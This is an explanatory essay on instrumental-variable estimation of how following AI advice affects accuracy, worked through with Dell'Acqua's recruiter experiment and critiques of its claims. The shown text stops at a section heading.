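# Does following better AI advice lower human accuracy? What instrumental-variable estimates can show

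## What it takes to measure the effect of following advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. Judges see risk scores when they set bail, doctors get suggestions from clinical software, and hiring managers see automated assessments of applicants. The accuracy of the final decisions depends partly on how good the advice is and partly on how people use it. Researchers can measure the quality of the advice by checking the recommendations against the truth, but it is harder to measure how much following the advice helps or hurts people.

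Suppose a recruiter is reading a CV, and an AI recommends calling the applicant for an interview. She *follows* the recommendation if her final decision matches it, whatever her reason, and overrides it otherwise. Suppose also that a researcher knows which applicants are good enough for the job, and so can mark each of the recruiter's decisions as correct or incorrect. Does following the AI make her more accurate than overriding it would? In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied a version of this question by randomly assigning AIs of different quality to 181 professional recruiters.

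### Why comparing followed and overridden decisions misleads

The obvious approach is to use the recruiter's records to compare her accuracy when she followed the AI with her accuracy when she overrode it. Suppose that in 100 decisions she followed the AI 40 times and was right in 38 (95%), and overrode it 60 times and was right in 32 (53%). Following the AI therefore appears to improve her accuracy a great deal.

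But if a manager drew that conclusion and told her to accept every recommendation, her accuracy would fall. The decision is yes or no, so in each of the 60 cases where she overrode the AI, one of them was right and the other was wrong. She was right in 32 and the AI was right in 28. Accepting every recommendation would give her 38 + 28 = 66 correct decisions in 100, down from her current 70.

The comparison fails because the recruiter did not choose at random which recommendations to follow. Often she already agreed with the AI. When a CV is plainly strong or plainly weak, recruiter and AI tend to reach the same verdict separately, and both tend to be right. These decisions count as following the advice even though the advice did not change them. Such agreement can be very common. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment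 at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not.

Hard cases bias the comparison in the other direction. A recruiter who cannot judge a CV may just accept the AI's suggestion. Such decisions are wrong more often whether or not she follows the AI, so they make following advice look worse than it is. The recruiter may also know something the AI does not. For example, she may override the AI because of something she has heard about a former employer, and be right. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, treat this kind of private information as an unobserved confounder,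 something outside the data that affects both the decision and its outcome. A researcher can adjust for the difficulty of a CV if the records include a measure of it, but not for something the recruiter knew and never wrote down.

Economists have long worried about this problem because the people they study mostly choose what happens to them. Imbens (2014) notes in *Instrumental Variables* that people who take a treatment may do so because they already differ from those who don't. The resulting error can be large enough to reverse a result. For example, American veterans of the Second World War earned more than nonveterans because of who got into the military. The economist Joshua Angrist reports that he and Alan Krueger used the order of the draft, which for some men depended on their day of birth, and found that veterans probably earned less than they would have without serving.

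### A random reminder

The draft order worked there because it pushed some men into service for a reason unrelated to their prospects. The same method can be used to measure the effect of following advice.

In an invented example, all recruiters in a firm use the same AI. A coin toss decides which of them also see a reminder at the top of the screen to consider its recommendation. Recruiters without the reminder follow the AI in 40% of their decisions and get 70% right. Recruiters with the reminder follow it in 60% of their decisions and get 74% right.

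Chance made the two groups, so apart from luck the reminder is the only thing that can account for the differences between them. The 4-point difference in accuracy is the *assignment effect*, which the literature also calls the intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone who got the reminder with everyone who did not, whether or not they followed the AI. The 20-point difference in following is the *first stage*. Dividing one by the other gives the *ratio estimate*, or Wald estimate, the simplest form of instrumental-variable estimation:

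(0.74 − 0.70) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2

In every 100 decisions, the reminder turned 20 from overriding into following and left the other 80 unchanged. If it did nothing else, the 4 extra correct decisions must all have come from those 20. The 0.2 therefore means that, *in the decisions that the reminder switched*, following the AI raised the chance of being right by 20 percentage points on average. With a yes-or-no decision, each switch either turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, so a net gain of 4 from 20 switches means that 12 helped and 8 hurt.

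The reminder is an *instrument*, meaning that it is randomly assigned, changes whether people follow advice, and affects accuracy in no other way. Imbens describes a similar design in a study of flu vaccination by McDonald, Hiu and Tierney. They randomly chose physicians to receive a letter reminding them of the coming flu season and encouraging them to vaccinate, then looked at hospital visits for flu among the patients. They did not randomly assign the vaccine itself.

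### The four conditions

Interpreting 4 divided by 20 as the effect of following requires four conditions. The first is *random assignment*, which means that chance alone decides who gets the reminder, so the groups are alike on average before it arrives. There must also be a *first stage*, meaning that the reminder changes how often people follow the AI. The *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that the reminder affects accuracy only through following. *Monotonicity* is the assumption that the reminder never makes anyone follow less, so a recruiter who gets it still follows every recommendation she would have followed without it.

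A researcher can arrange random assignment and can see the first stage in the data. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, describe the other two conditions as untestable and say that researchers have to argue for them case by case. They also warn that randomising the instrument does not secure the exclusion restriction. In the flu study, randomisation ensures that the physicians who got letters resembled those who did not, but the letters may have changed more than vaccination. If they also prompted physicians to give patients other advice about avoiding flu, hospital visits could fall for reasons unrelated to the vaccine, and the ratio would wrongly include that drop in the vaccine's estimated effect.

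The exclusion restriction can fail even among people whose behaviour the instrument does not change. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, uses simple examples to argue that in some common settings these are the people for whom it is likely to fail. In the flu case, they would include a patient who would get the vaccine with or without the letter but gets the extra advice because of the letter. Any benefit she gets from that advice is counted in the top of the ratio, although she adds nothing to the bottom.

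The invented reminder avoids this difficulty only because the example is so simple. Everyone has the same AI and every decision is yes or no, so whether a decision is correct depends only on whether the AI was right about that CV and whether the recruiter followed it. The reminder can't change whether the AI was right, so it can affect accuracy only by changing whether recruiters follow the advice. This argument would fail if there were several options, because a recruiter who would override the AI with or without the reminder might pick a better alternative after reading it.

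Monotonicity is less safe, even here. A reminder might irritate some recruiters or prompt them to reread the CV, and they might then override a recommendation they would otherwise have accepted. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social program, one more lenient than the other. Monotonicity would require the lenient official to admit *every* applicant whom the strict one would admit, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria.

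*Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variable Models*, by Imbens and Rubin, also lists the assumption that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Tossing the coin before each CV could violate this, because a recruiter who saw a reminder on one CV might still be thinking of it at the next. Tossing once per recruiter avoids the problem, provided the recruiters do not talk to each other about the reminder.

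### Whose average it is

The decisions that follow the advice only because of the reminder are the *compliers*. The term can also refer to people if each person makes one decision. The main result of Imbens and Angrist is that the ratio is the average effect of following the advice among compliers only.

For each decision, let D(1) be 1 if the recruiter would follow the AI with the reminder and 0 if she would override it, and define D(0) the same way without the reminder. Let Y(1) be 1 if the decision would be correct if she followed the AI and 0 if not, and define Y(0) the same way for overriding it. The effect of following on that decision is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes this effect, because she makes the decision only once.

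Now compare the two groups. Where D(1) and D(0) are equal, the reminder changes nothing and the decision drops out of the comparison. That leaves the decisions that the reminder moves towards the AI and any that it moves away:

assignment effect = (share moved towards the AI) × (average effect of following among them) − (share moved away) × (average effect of following among them)

Under monotonicity, no decisions are moved away from the AI, so the second term is zero. The share of decisions moved towards the AI then equals the first stage. Dividing by the first stage leaves the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among the compliers, which are the decisions with D(1) = 1 and D(0) = 0.

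The second term in the equation can make the estimate negative even when following the AI helps on average in both groups. Suppose the reminder moved 30 decisions in 100 towards the AI's advice and 10 away from it. The first stage would still be 20 points. If the AI is right in 18 of the 30, following it raises accuracy there by 0.2 on average. If it is right in 9 of the 10, following it raises accuracy there by 0.8. The 30 switches then gain 6 correct decisions and the 10 lose 8, so the estimate is −2/20, or −0.1.

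Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996) show in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* that the ratio of the two assignment effects can be interpreted as the average effect for compliers only under the instrumental-variable assumptions.

Even when every condition holds, compliers may differ greatly from other decisions. The table gives one set of counts that fits the invented example, including the recruiter's record given earlier, with an AI that is right about 66 CVs in 100.

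| Decisions | Number in 100 | AI right | AI wrong | Average effect of following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed with or without the reminder | 40 | 38 | 2 | +0.9 |
| Followed only with the reminder (compliers) | 20 | 12 | 8 | +0.2 |
| Overridden with or without the reminder | 40 | 16 | 24 | −0.2 |

The ratio estimate of 0.2 is the effect of following the AI in the middle row only. Someone who took it for the effect of following in general might order recruiters to accept the AI's recommendation on the remaining 40 decisions too, expecting 8 more correct decisions. There would be 8 fewer, and accuracy would drop from 74% to 66%, which is what the AI achieves alone. A more forceful reminder that also led recruiters to follow the AI on some decisions in the bottom row would have different compliers, and could produce a different estimate with the same recruiters and the same AI.

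Researchers also cannot identify individual compliers. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the people who take a treatment are a mixture of those who would have taken it anyway and compliers who took it because of their assignment. A recommendation followed in the reminder group could be one that would have been followed anyway or one that was followed because of the reminder. But researchers can describe the compliers in words. In a study of the Vietnam draft lottery that Imbens and Angrist discuss, they are the men who would have served if they drew a low number but not if they drew a high one. The estimated effect of service on earnings applies to those men, not to volunteers who would have joined anyway.

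### The effect of a better AI and the effect of following

When studying people's accuracy, it is easy to confuse the effect of getting a better AI with the effect of following the AI.

Random assignment answers the first question directly. If recruiters are randomly given either a better or a worse AI, the difference in accuracy between the two groups is the assignment effect. Estimating it requires neither the exclusion restriction nor monotonicity. The effect includes everything that changes with the AI, including the quality of the recommendations, how often recruiters follow them, and how closely they read the CVs. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked a question of this kind in Dane County, comparing bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. They found that showing the recommendation to the judge did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions, and they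 did not need to determine when the judge had followed it.

The second question needs the further assumptions, and whether it is worth answering depends on how the answer will be used. Imbens illustrates this with the Fulton fish market in New York. Storms at sea make fish scarcer and raise the price, so weather can serve as an instrument for price. On stormy days the logarithm of the price was 0.34 higher and the logarithm of the quantity sold was 0.36 lower. The ratio of the quantity change to the price change, about −1.1, estimates how strongly buyers respond to price. A trader predicting sales from the weather needs only the drop in quantity, but an official planning a tax on fish needs the ratio, because a tax changes the price without a storm.

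A firm choosing between two AIs is in the trader's position. It needs to know how accurate its recruiters are with each, which a well-run experiment will measure. A firm that plans to keep its AI and train recruiters to follow it more often or less often is in the official's position, and needs to know how following the advice affects accuracy. If accuracy were lower with the better AI, that would be good evidence about which AI to buy, but it would not establish that following the advice caused the difference. Dell'Acqua's recruiters received different AIs rather than a reminder about the same one, so the advice itself changed along with the rate of following. Whether the four conditions hold in that case needs a separate argument.

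## The recruiter experiment and its estimates

Dell'Acqua ran the recruiter experiment to test an idea he calls "falling asleep at the wheel". As an AI gets better, people working with it have less reason to check its recommendations, so they may miss mistakes they would once have caught. He built a formal model in which a more precise AI can make decisions less accurate for this reason, then looked for this effect among professionals doing their usual kind of work.

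The recruiter study (Dell'Acqua, 2022) still seems to be a working paper. His later article in *Organization Science*, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, cites research from 2026 but lists the study as a 2022 working paper. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an article in *Management Science*, does the same. His doctoral thesis at Columbia has a chapter on keeping people engaged when they work with AI, which appears to cover the same experiment. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

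### The task

Dell'Acqua hired the 181 recruiters, all with at least a year's experience in recruitment, through an online freelancing platform. He paid each of them for one hour at their own rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The job advertisement described an ordinary assignment in which a consultancy needed help choosing whom to interview from a client's many applications.

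Each recruiter screened 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time. The screen showed the applicant's name and buttons that opened sections of the CV, such as education. The recruiter decided whether to offer each applicant an interview, then rated her confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. She could select as many applicants as she liked. Her instructions were to judge only mathematical ability. The software recorded how long she spent on each CV and how many times she clicked.

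In real hiring it is hard to know which of these decisions are correct, partly because a firm never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Dell'Acqua built the CVs from PIAAC, an OECD survey that measures the numeracy and other skills of adults in 24 countries, so he knew how good every "applicant" was at maths. A decision was correct if the recruiter interviewed someone above a set threshold or turned down someone below it.

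The first 12 CVs were practice. Recruiters reviewed 4 of them without an AI and 8 with whichever AI they had, and after each one they learned whether their decision was correct. They then reviewed the remaining 32 without feedback. The bonus and the main results are based only on these 32.

### The four arms

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with a perfect AI, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The 75% arm had 46 recruiters, and the other arms had 45 each. Dell'Acqua also balanced the arms on gender, race, hourly rate and the recruiters' history on the platform.

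The two imperfect AIs were real algorithms from an earlier experiment, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 software engineers to predict people's maths ability from the same survey data. The 85% AI was the best algorithm the engineers produced. The 75% AI combined two algorithms from the middle of the ranking. The perfect AI reported the right answer instead of predicting it.

The instructions told recruiters that their AI's recommendations had been correct in about 75% of cases, about 85%, or more than 99%, depending on which AI they had. Recruiters could try to check this in the practice rounds, but they could not have learned much from 8 recommendations. On average, an AI that is right 85% of the time makes 1.2 mistakes in 8 recommendations, and one that is right 75% of the time makes 2. Most of what recruiters believed about the difference between these two AIs therefore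 probably came from the instructions.

Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed a simple attention check. He reports that they were spread evenly across the arms and that including them gives consistent results. This left 162 recruiters who made 32 decisions each, or 5,184 in total. The comparison between the 85% AI and the 75% AI uses half of these, 2,592 decisions by 81 recruiters. He randomised recruiters rather than decisions, and one recruiter's decisions tend to resemble each other, so each group has closer to 40 independent observations than 1,300. His standard errors account for the similarity among each recruiter's decisions.

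### Following and accuracy

The table below shows the average for recruiters with no AI. For the other arms, it shows that average plus the estimated effect of the AI. The estimates adjust for which CV the recruiter was reading, how far through the task she was, and characteristics such as education and hourly rate.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
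| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on the 10-point score | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per CV | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per CV | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it 20.8 percentage points more often than those with the 75% AI followed theirs. This difference is the first stage for comparing the two arms. The standard errors of the two rates, which measure how much each would vary by chance if someone repeated the experiment, are 0.8 and 1.4 points, so the gap is far too large to attribute to chance.

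With a perfect AI, following the advice and being correct are the same thing, so every override is a mistake and the two percentages in the last column should match, which they do to within rounding. The column also shows how reluctant people can be to hand over a decision. These recruiters had read that the AI was almost never wrong, but they still overrode about 15% of its recommendations.

The two imperfect AIs had much smaller effects on accuracy. Compared with having no AI, the 75% AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points (standard error 1.5) and the 85% AI raised it by 2.1 points (standard error 1.4). Recruiters with the better AI therefore did 1 point worse than recruiters with the worse one. This is the direction Dell'Acqua predicted, but the p-value is 0.52. If the two AIs had the same effect on accuracy, about half of experiments like this one would produce a gap at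 least this large by chance.

A 1-point gap with a p-value of 0.52 implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a drop in accuracy of about 4 points with the better AI to a rise of about 2, but not with a rise of 10 points, which is how much better the advice itself was. So the experiment gives good evidence that most of the improvement in the AI did not carry over into the recruiters' decisions, but very little evidence that those decisions got worse.

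People have often described the result more strongly than this. Dell'Acqua's abstract states that recruiters with the higher-quality AI were less accurate. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and gives no p-values. In his book *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong for this experiment. On both measures of accuracy, recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those with none, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

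Dell'Acqua also argues that the benefit of the 75% AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. Among recruiters who reported considerable experience in HR, the 75% AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the 85% AI raised it by 1.0. Among the rest, the 75% AI raised it by 0.4 points and the 85% AI by 2.5. However, the standard errors of these four estimates range from 1.7 to 3.8 points, and he does not report a test of whether the two groups of recruiters differ. He also asked about experience after the task, so a recruiter's answer could have depended on how well she thought she had done.

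The evidence is even weaker for the claim, made in the abstract and both popular accounts, that recruiters with the 75% AI got better at using it. The AI raised accuracy by 3.3 points on the first 16 scored CVs and by 3.1 points on the last 16. Recruiters with the AI became more accurate as they went on, but so did those without AI, who went from 70.9% to 73.8% correct. If recruiters learned anything specific to the AI, they must have learned it mostly during the practice rounds, which this comparison leaves out.

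### The 10-point score

The evidence that the better AI made recruiters worse comes mainly from the second measure of accuracy, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Dell'Acqua places each decision on a scale from 1 to 10. Decisions to interview run from 6 ("not confident at all") to 10 ("extremely confident"), and decisions against an interview run from 5 down to 1 as confidence rises. He then measures how far the decision is from the ideal, which is 10 for an applicant above the threshold and 1 for an applicant below it, and rescales the result so that higher is better.

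If c is the recruiter's confidence from 1 to 5, this comes to:

score for a correct decision = 5 + c

score for a wrong decision = 6 − c

A correct decision scores between 6 and 10, and a wrong one between 1 and 5. Recruiters score highest when they are confident in their correct decisions and unsure of their wrong ones.

On this score, the 75% AI raised accuracy by 0.292 points and the 85% AI raised it by 0.079. The gap of 0.213 has a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 when Dell'Acqua also adjusts for recruiters' experience and their accuracy on the first 4 CVs. He treats the difference as significant, but the p-value is at the edge of the usual threshold, and the other main measure shows almost no difference.

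The score can also change when no decision does. Suppose two recruiters choose the same applicants and each get 24 out of 32 decisions right. The first is "very confident" (4) about every decision, so she scores 9 on each correct one and 2 on each wrong one, for an average of 7.25. The second is also "very confident" when she is right, but only "confident" (3) when she is wrong, so she scores 3 on each wrong decision and averages 7.5. The difference of 0.25 between their scores is larger than the gap between the two arms of the experiment.

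This lets us estimate roughly how much of the gap came from better decisions. Recruiters who were right 72.3% of the time and "very confident" throughout would average 7.06, very close to the actual 7.08 for recruiters with no AI. At that level of confidence, a correct decision scores 7 points more than a wrong one. The 1-percentage-point difference in accuracy would then account for 0.01 × 7 = 0.07 of the 0.213. The remaining 0.14 or so, about two thirds of the gap, would have to come from confidence.

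Dell'Acqua does not report confidence separately, so it is hard to know what happened. Recruiters with the 75% AI may have been better at recognising which of their decisions were doubtful, which would help a firm that used their confidence to decide which CVs deserve a second look. Or they may just have felt surer of everything because they had spent longer reading. Being more confident in every decision raises the average score of anyone who is right more than half the time, even if her judgment has not improved.

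### Time and clicks

If better AI makes people less attentive, recruiters with the 85% AI should have put less work into each CV. They spent about 19 seconds on each, compared with about 30 for recruiters with the 75% AI (p < 0.005). This is the clearest behavioural difference between the two arms, apart from how often recruiters followed the AI's advice.

Recruiters with no AI spent 20.2 seconds per CV. The 85% AI lowered this by 1.4 seconds (standard error 1.7), so there is no good evidence that it made people faster. The 75% AI raised it by 10 seconds (standard error 2.8), or about 50%, which makes the worse AI the unusual arm. Dell'Acqua describes the difference between the two AI arms as recruiters falling asleep when the AI was good. The times fit at least as well with the 75% AI making recruiters more alert or giving them more to do. A recruiter who distrusts a recommendation has to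 judge the CV herself and then decide how to handle any disagreement, which takes longer than just judging the CV.

Recruiters with the 75% AI did not clearly look at more information, either. Dell'Acqua uses clicks as a second measure of effort, because recruiters had to click to open each section of a CV. They averaged 8.7 clicks with the 75% AI and 8.2 with the 85% AI (p = 0.29, or 0.49 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy). If the 75% AI prompted extra effort, most of it went into thinking about the same information for longer.

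Time spent is also an imperfect measure of attention. The slower recruiters received worse advice but were about as accurate as the faster ones. The extra ten seconds they spent on each CV may have made up for the worse advice. But because time and advice quality changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### The instrumental estimates

Dell'Acqua next asks whether following the AI more often caused the lower accuracy. He uses the random assignment of recruiters to arms as an instrument for how often they followed the AI, and reports two sets of estimates.

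The first set of estimates uses all four arms. In these estimates, following the AI raises the share of correct decisions by 0.102 (standard error 0.017), or about 10 percentage points, and the 10-point score by 0.600 (standard error 0.136). He finds this unsurprising, since the AI gives people useful information.

With more than two arms, the calculation is no longer one simple ratio. It amounts to plotting each arm as a point, with its rate of following on the horizontal axis and its gain in accuracy on the vertical axis, and finding the slope of the straight line that fits the points best. Recruiters with no AI sit at zero on both axes, because Dell'Acqua counts them as never following. The other points are:

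- 75% AI: following 0.531, gain 0.031
- 85% AI: following 0.739, gain 0.021
- perfect AI: following 0.849, gain 0.125

If the arms are of equal size, the slope is 0.104, close to the published 0.102. The perfect AI has by far the largest gain and is furthest to the right, so it largely determines the slope. Without it, the same calculation gives about 0.03. The positive estimate therefore mostly reflects what happens when people follow an AI that is always right, and is a poor guide to what happens when they follow an ordinary one.

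The second set of estimates compares only the two imperfect AIs, and it is the source of the claim that following better advice lowers accuracy. With just two arms, the calculation is the simple ratio from the reminder example, the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in following. For the share of correct decisions:

(0.021 − 0.031) / (0.739 − 0.531) = −0.010 / 0.208 ≈ −0.05

For the 10-point score:

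(0.079 − 0.292) / (0.739 − 0.531) = −0.213 / 0.208 ≈ −1.02

The published figures are −0.041 (standard error 0.078) and −1.079 (standard error 0.591). They differ slightly from the hand calculation because Dell'Acqua estimated them using only the recruiters in these two arms, which changes the adjustments for CVs and recruiters a little.

Interpreted as in the reminder example, the estimate of −0.041 would mean that following the AI lowered recruiters' chance of being right by about 4 percentage points in cases where they followed it only because they had the better AI. This interpretation depends on the exclusion restriction, which is doubtful when the advice itself differs between the arms.

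Even if every condition held, the estimate would be too imprecise to settle the question. With a standard error of 0.078, its 95% confidence interval runs from a 19-percentage-point fall in the chance of being right to an 11-percentage-point rise. The estimate for the 10-point score is more suggestive, at about 1.8 standard errors below zero (a p-value of about 0.07). Dell'Acqua marks it as significant only at the 10% level.

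These estimates also add no new evidence that accuracy fell. The first stage is large and precisely measured, so dividing by 0.208 essentially multiplies the assignment effect and its standard error by about 5. A difference of 1 point with a standard error of 1.6 becomes one of about 5 points with a standard error of about 8. The estimate is larger, but the evidence that following the 85% AI made recruiters less accurate is only as strong as the evidence that recruiters with that AI were less accurate.

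Dell'Acqua interprets the estimates much more confidently. He writes that the increase in following the 85% AI "leads to lower performance", because recruiters with the better AI were more likely to accept its recommendations instead of relying on their own experience. He concludes that a firm may get the best decisions from people and AI together by using a lower-quality AI. He would prefer that firms design "custom AI" to keep people engaged where their attention is useful, rather than use deliberately bad AI. He also suggests that stronger incentives might help.

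### Collins's critique

The behavioural economist Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers, arguing that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. He points out that recruiters were about equally accurate with no AI, the 75% AI and the 85% AI, and finds the comparison with the AI working alone more striking. Recruiters with the 75% AI were right 75.4% of the time, so they added almost nothing to it. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right 74.4% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

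Recruiters with the 85% AI overrode it in about 26 of every 100 decisions. Their accuracy was more than 10 points below the AI's, so they must have been wrong in about 18 of those 26. Following the AI in all 26 would have raised their accuracy by more than 10 points. A negative instrumental-variable estimate would not contradict this, because it applies only to the compliers.

It is less clear how far his conclusion extends beyond the experiment. Dell'Acqua is most worried about jobs in which people have information that the machine lacks, such as what a former colleague said about an applicant. These recruiters probably had little such information, because they were guessing strangers' maths ability from a few facts, and the engineers had built the algorithms from the same survey. A person has much less to contribute to that task than to a job in which she can call an applicant's former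 colleagues.

Collins also objects that the two AIs came with different descriptions as well as different accuracy. In the instructions for the 85% AI, recruiters read that it had been performing "very well", that the firm was "very pleased" with the candidates it selected, and that it had made "a few mistakes" on close calls. For the 75% AI, the wording was "well", "pleased" and "some mistakes". The 85% AI's recommendations were described as correct in the "vast majority" of cases, and the 75% AI's in the "large majority". Any of these phrases could have changed how recruiters behaved. Collins suspects that the percentages themselves had no effect, because people tend not to react differently to numbers in that range.

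This does not undermine the random assignment. But Dell'Acqua gave each group a package of recommendations, a stated accuracy and some praise, and we can't tell from the results which part mattered. If recruiters relaxed because they read that the firm was very pleased with the AI, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it with less praise. Collins suggests testing this by giving people the 85% AI with the other AI's description.

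Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, citing a weak treatment and a p-value that barely reaches 0.05. The p-value is a good reason for doubt. His point about the treatment is only partly right, since it changed the rate of following the advice by 21 percentage points and increased the time spent on each CV by half. He is more optimistic that the findings on time and effort would replicate.

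Collins also understood that the preregistration, the plan Dell'Acqua filed before contacting any recruiters, gave priority to the confidence-weighted 10-point score. Collins could not check this because the plan was under embargo. Dell'Acqua's paper describes both accuracy measures as preregistered. If the plan did name the 10-point score as the main outcome, the score's borderline p-value would deserve somewhat more weight, because Dell'Acqua could not have chosen that measure after seeing the results.

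## What counts as following AI advice

The instrumental estimates from the recruiter experiment depend on what counts as following. Dell'Acqua codes a decision as 1 if the recruiter followed the recommendation and 0 otherwise, where "followed" appears to mean that the decision matched the recommendation. But he interprets the results as showing more than a match, writing, for example, that recruiters with worse AI were less likely to "automatically select" the candidate it recommended.

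A recruiter can match a recommendation without paying any attention to it. The AI has *influence* only if it changes her decision, so that without it she would have decided otherwise. Suppose a recruiter screens 100 CVs with an AI, and suppose we also knew what she would have decided about each one without it:

| | Final decision matches the AI | Final decision differs from the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
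| Would have matched it anyway | 63 | 2 | 65 |
| Would have differed from it | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

She follows the AI in 75 decisions, but it influences only 14. In 12 of these she comes round to the recommendation, and in 2 she turns against a recommendation that she would have matched if she had never seen it. In symbols:

follow rate = agreement without the AI + decisions moved towards it − decisions moved away from it = 65 + 12 − 2

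A researcher who records only her final decisions knows the bottom row of the table and has to guess at the rest.

People often agree with an AI without being influenced by it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared people's unaided judgments with an AI's in 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The people and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases on average, ranging from 20% for experienced doctors examining colonoscopy videos to 49% for people trying to identify fake hotel reviews. In a typical task of this kind, someone who ignored the AI completely would still follow it, in the sense of giving the same answer, about two thirds of the time.

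Even when the AI does influence a decision, it can be hard to tell how. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The workers saw an AI's prediction and had between 10 and 25 seconds to make their own. Those with the most time were more likely to disagree with the AI's wrong predictions, although the evidence was weak. Rastogi and colleagues took this as a sign that people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it if they have time. Collins points out that they could observe only disagreement, so the workers might instead have been deferring to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to.

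### A recruiter who never looks at the AI

Imagine a recruiter who covers up the recommendations and judges every CV herself. Like the recruiters with no AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment, she is right 72.3% of the time. Because the decision is yes or no, she matches the AI when both of them are right and when both are wrong. Suppose her mistakes are independent of the AI's, meaning that she is no more or less likely to be wrong about the CVs it gets wrong. She will then match:

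- the 75% AI in (0.723 × 0.75) + (0.277 × 0.25) ≈ 61% of decisions
- the 85% AI in (0.723 × 0.85) + (0.277 × 0.15) ≈ 66% of decisions

By the usual definition she follows the better AI more often, although she has made exactly the same decisions. (Dell'Acqua does not report this calculation or those below, which are arithmetic from his published tables.)

Her follow rate rises because the recommendations have changed. Suppose the 85% AI differs from the 75% AI on only 10 CVs in every 100, and is right on all 10. She is right about roughly 7 of those 10 applicants. Her decisions on these 7 used to differ from the recommendation and now match it, and the reverse is true for the other 3. With unrounded figures, her follow rate rises by about 4.5 points.

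The first stage in the recruiter experiment was 20.8 points, so if the recruiters' mistakes were independent of the AI's, about a fifth of it could have come from better recommendations alone. Without that assumption, someone who is right 72.3% of the time and never looks at the AI could match the 75% AI in anywhere from 47% to 97% of decisions, and the 85% AI in 57% to 87%, depending on how often their mistakes coincide with the AI's. The actual follow rates, 53.1% and 73.9%, both fall inside these ranges, so they don't prove that the recruiters looked at the recommendations. The extra ten seconds that recruiters with the 75% AI spent on each CV are better evidence that they did.

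### Why recruiters matched the 75% AI so rarely

The 53.1% rate is also odd because it is well below the 61% expected of someone who never looks. Its standard error is 1.4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Perhaps the recruiters and the AI rarely made mistakes about the same applicants. In every 100 decisions, recruiters with the 75% AI got 24.6 wrong and the AI got 25 wrong. If these mistakes had never coincided, the recruiters would have disagreed with the AI on 49.6 decisions. They disagreed on 46.9, so both must have been wrong on only about 1.4. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 6.

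This would be surprising, because the instructions told recruiters that the AI's mistakes were on close calls, where a person would presumably struggle too. Two of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used offer a rough comparison. People judging hotel reviews without advice were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would have disagreed on 49% of reviews, and they did. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so independent mistakes would have produced 24% disagreement. They actually disagreed on 22%, so their mistakes coincided slightly more often than chance would predict. Screening CVs may be different, but these results give no reason to expect people and AIs to err on different cases.

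Recruiters may instead have reacted against an AI they had been told was wrong a quarter of the time. But doing this indiscriminately would have made them less accurate. When a recruiter and the 75% AI make independent mistakes and reach the same verdict, they are right about 89% of the time. Reversing 8 of those verdicts in every 100 decisions would lower accuracy by about 6 points, but recruiters with the 75% AI were 3 points more accurate than those with no AI. So they would have had to react against the AI mainly when it was wrong. The published averages imply that they rejected nearly 24 of its 25 mistakes in every 100 decisions, which is hard to believe of people who misjudged more than a quarter of the applicants on their own.

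The coding may also be responsible. In a questionnaire after the task, Dell'Acqua asked recruiters about the "AI-recommended score", so they may have seen a score as well as, or instead of, a yes or no. If he counted a decision as following the advice only when it was close enough to that score, the follow rate would be lower than the rate of yes-or-no agreement. He does not describe the coding in enough detail to rule this out. The questionnaire also asked recruiters whether they had ignored the AI's advice, but he does not report their answers. What he has published is not enough to choose between these explanations.

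### What following does to a yes-or-no decision

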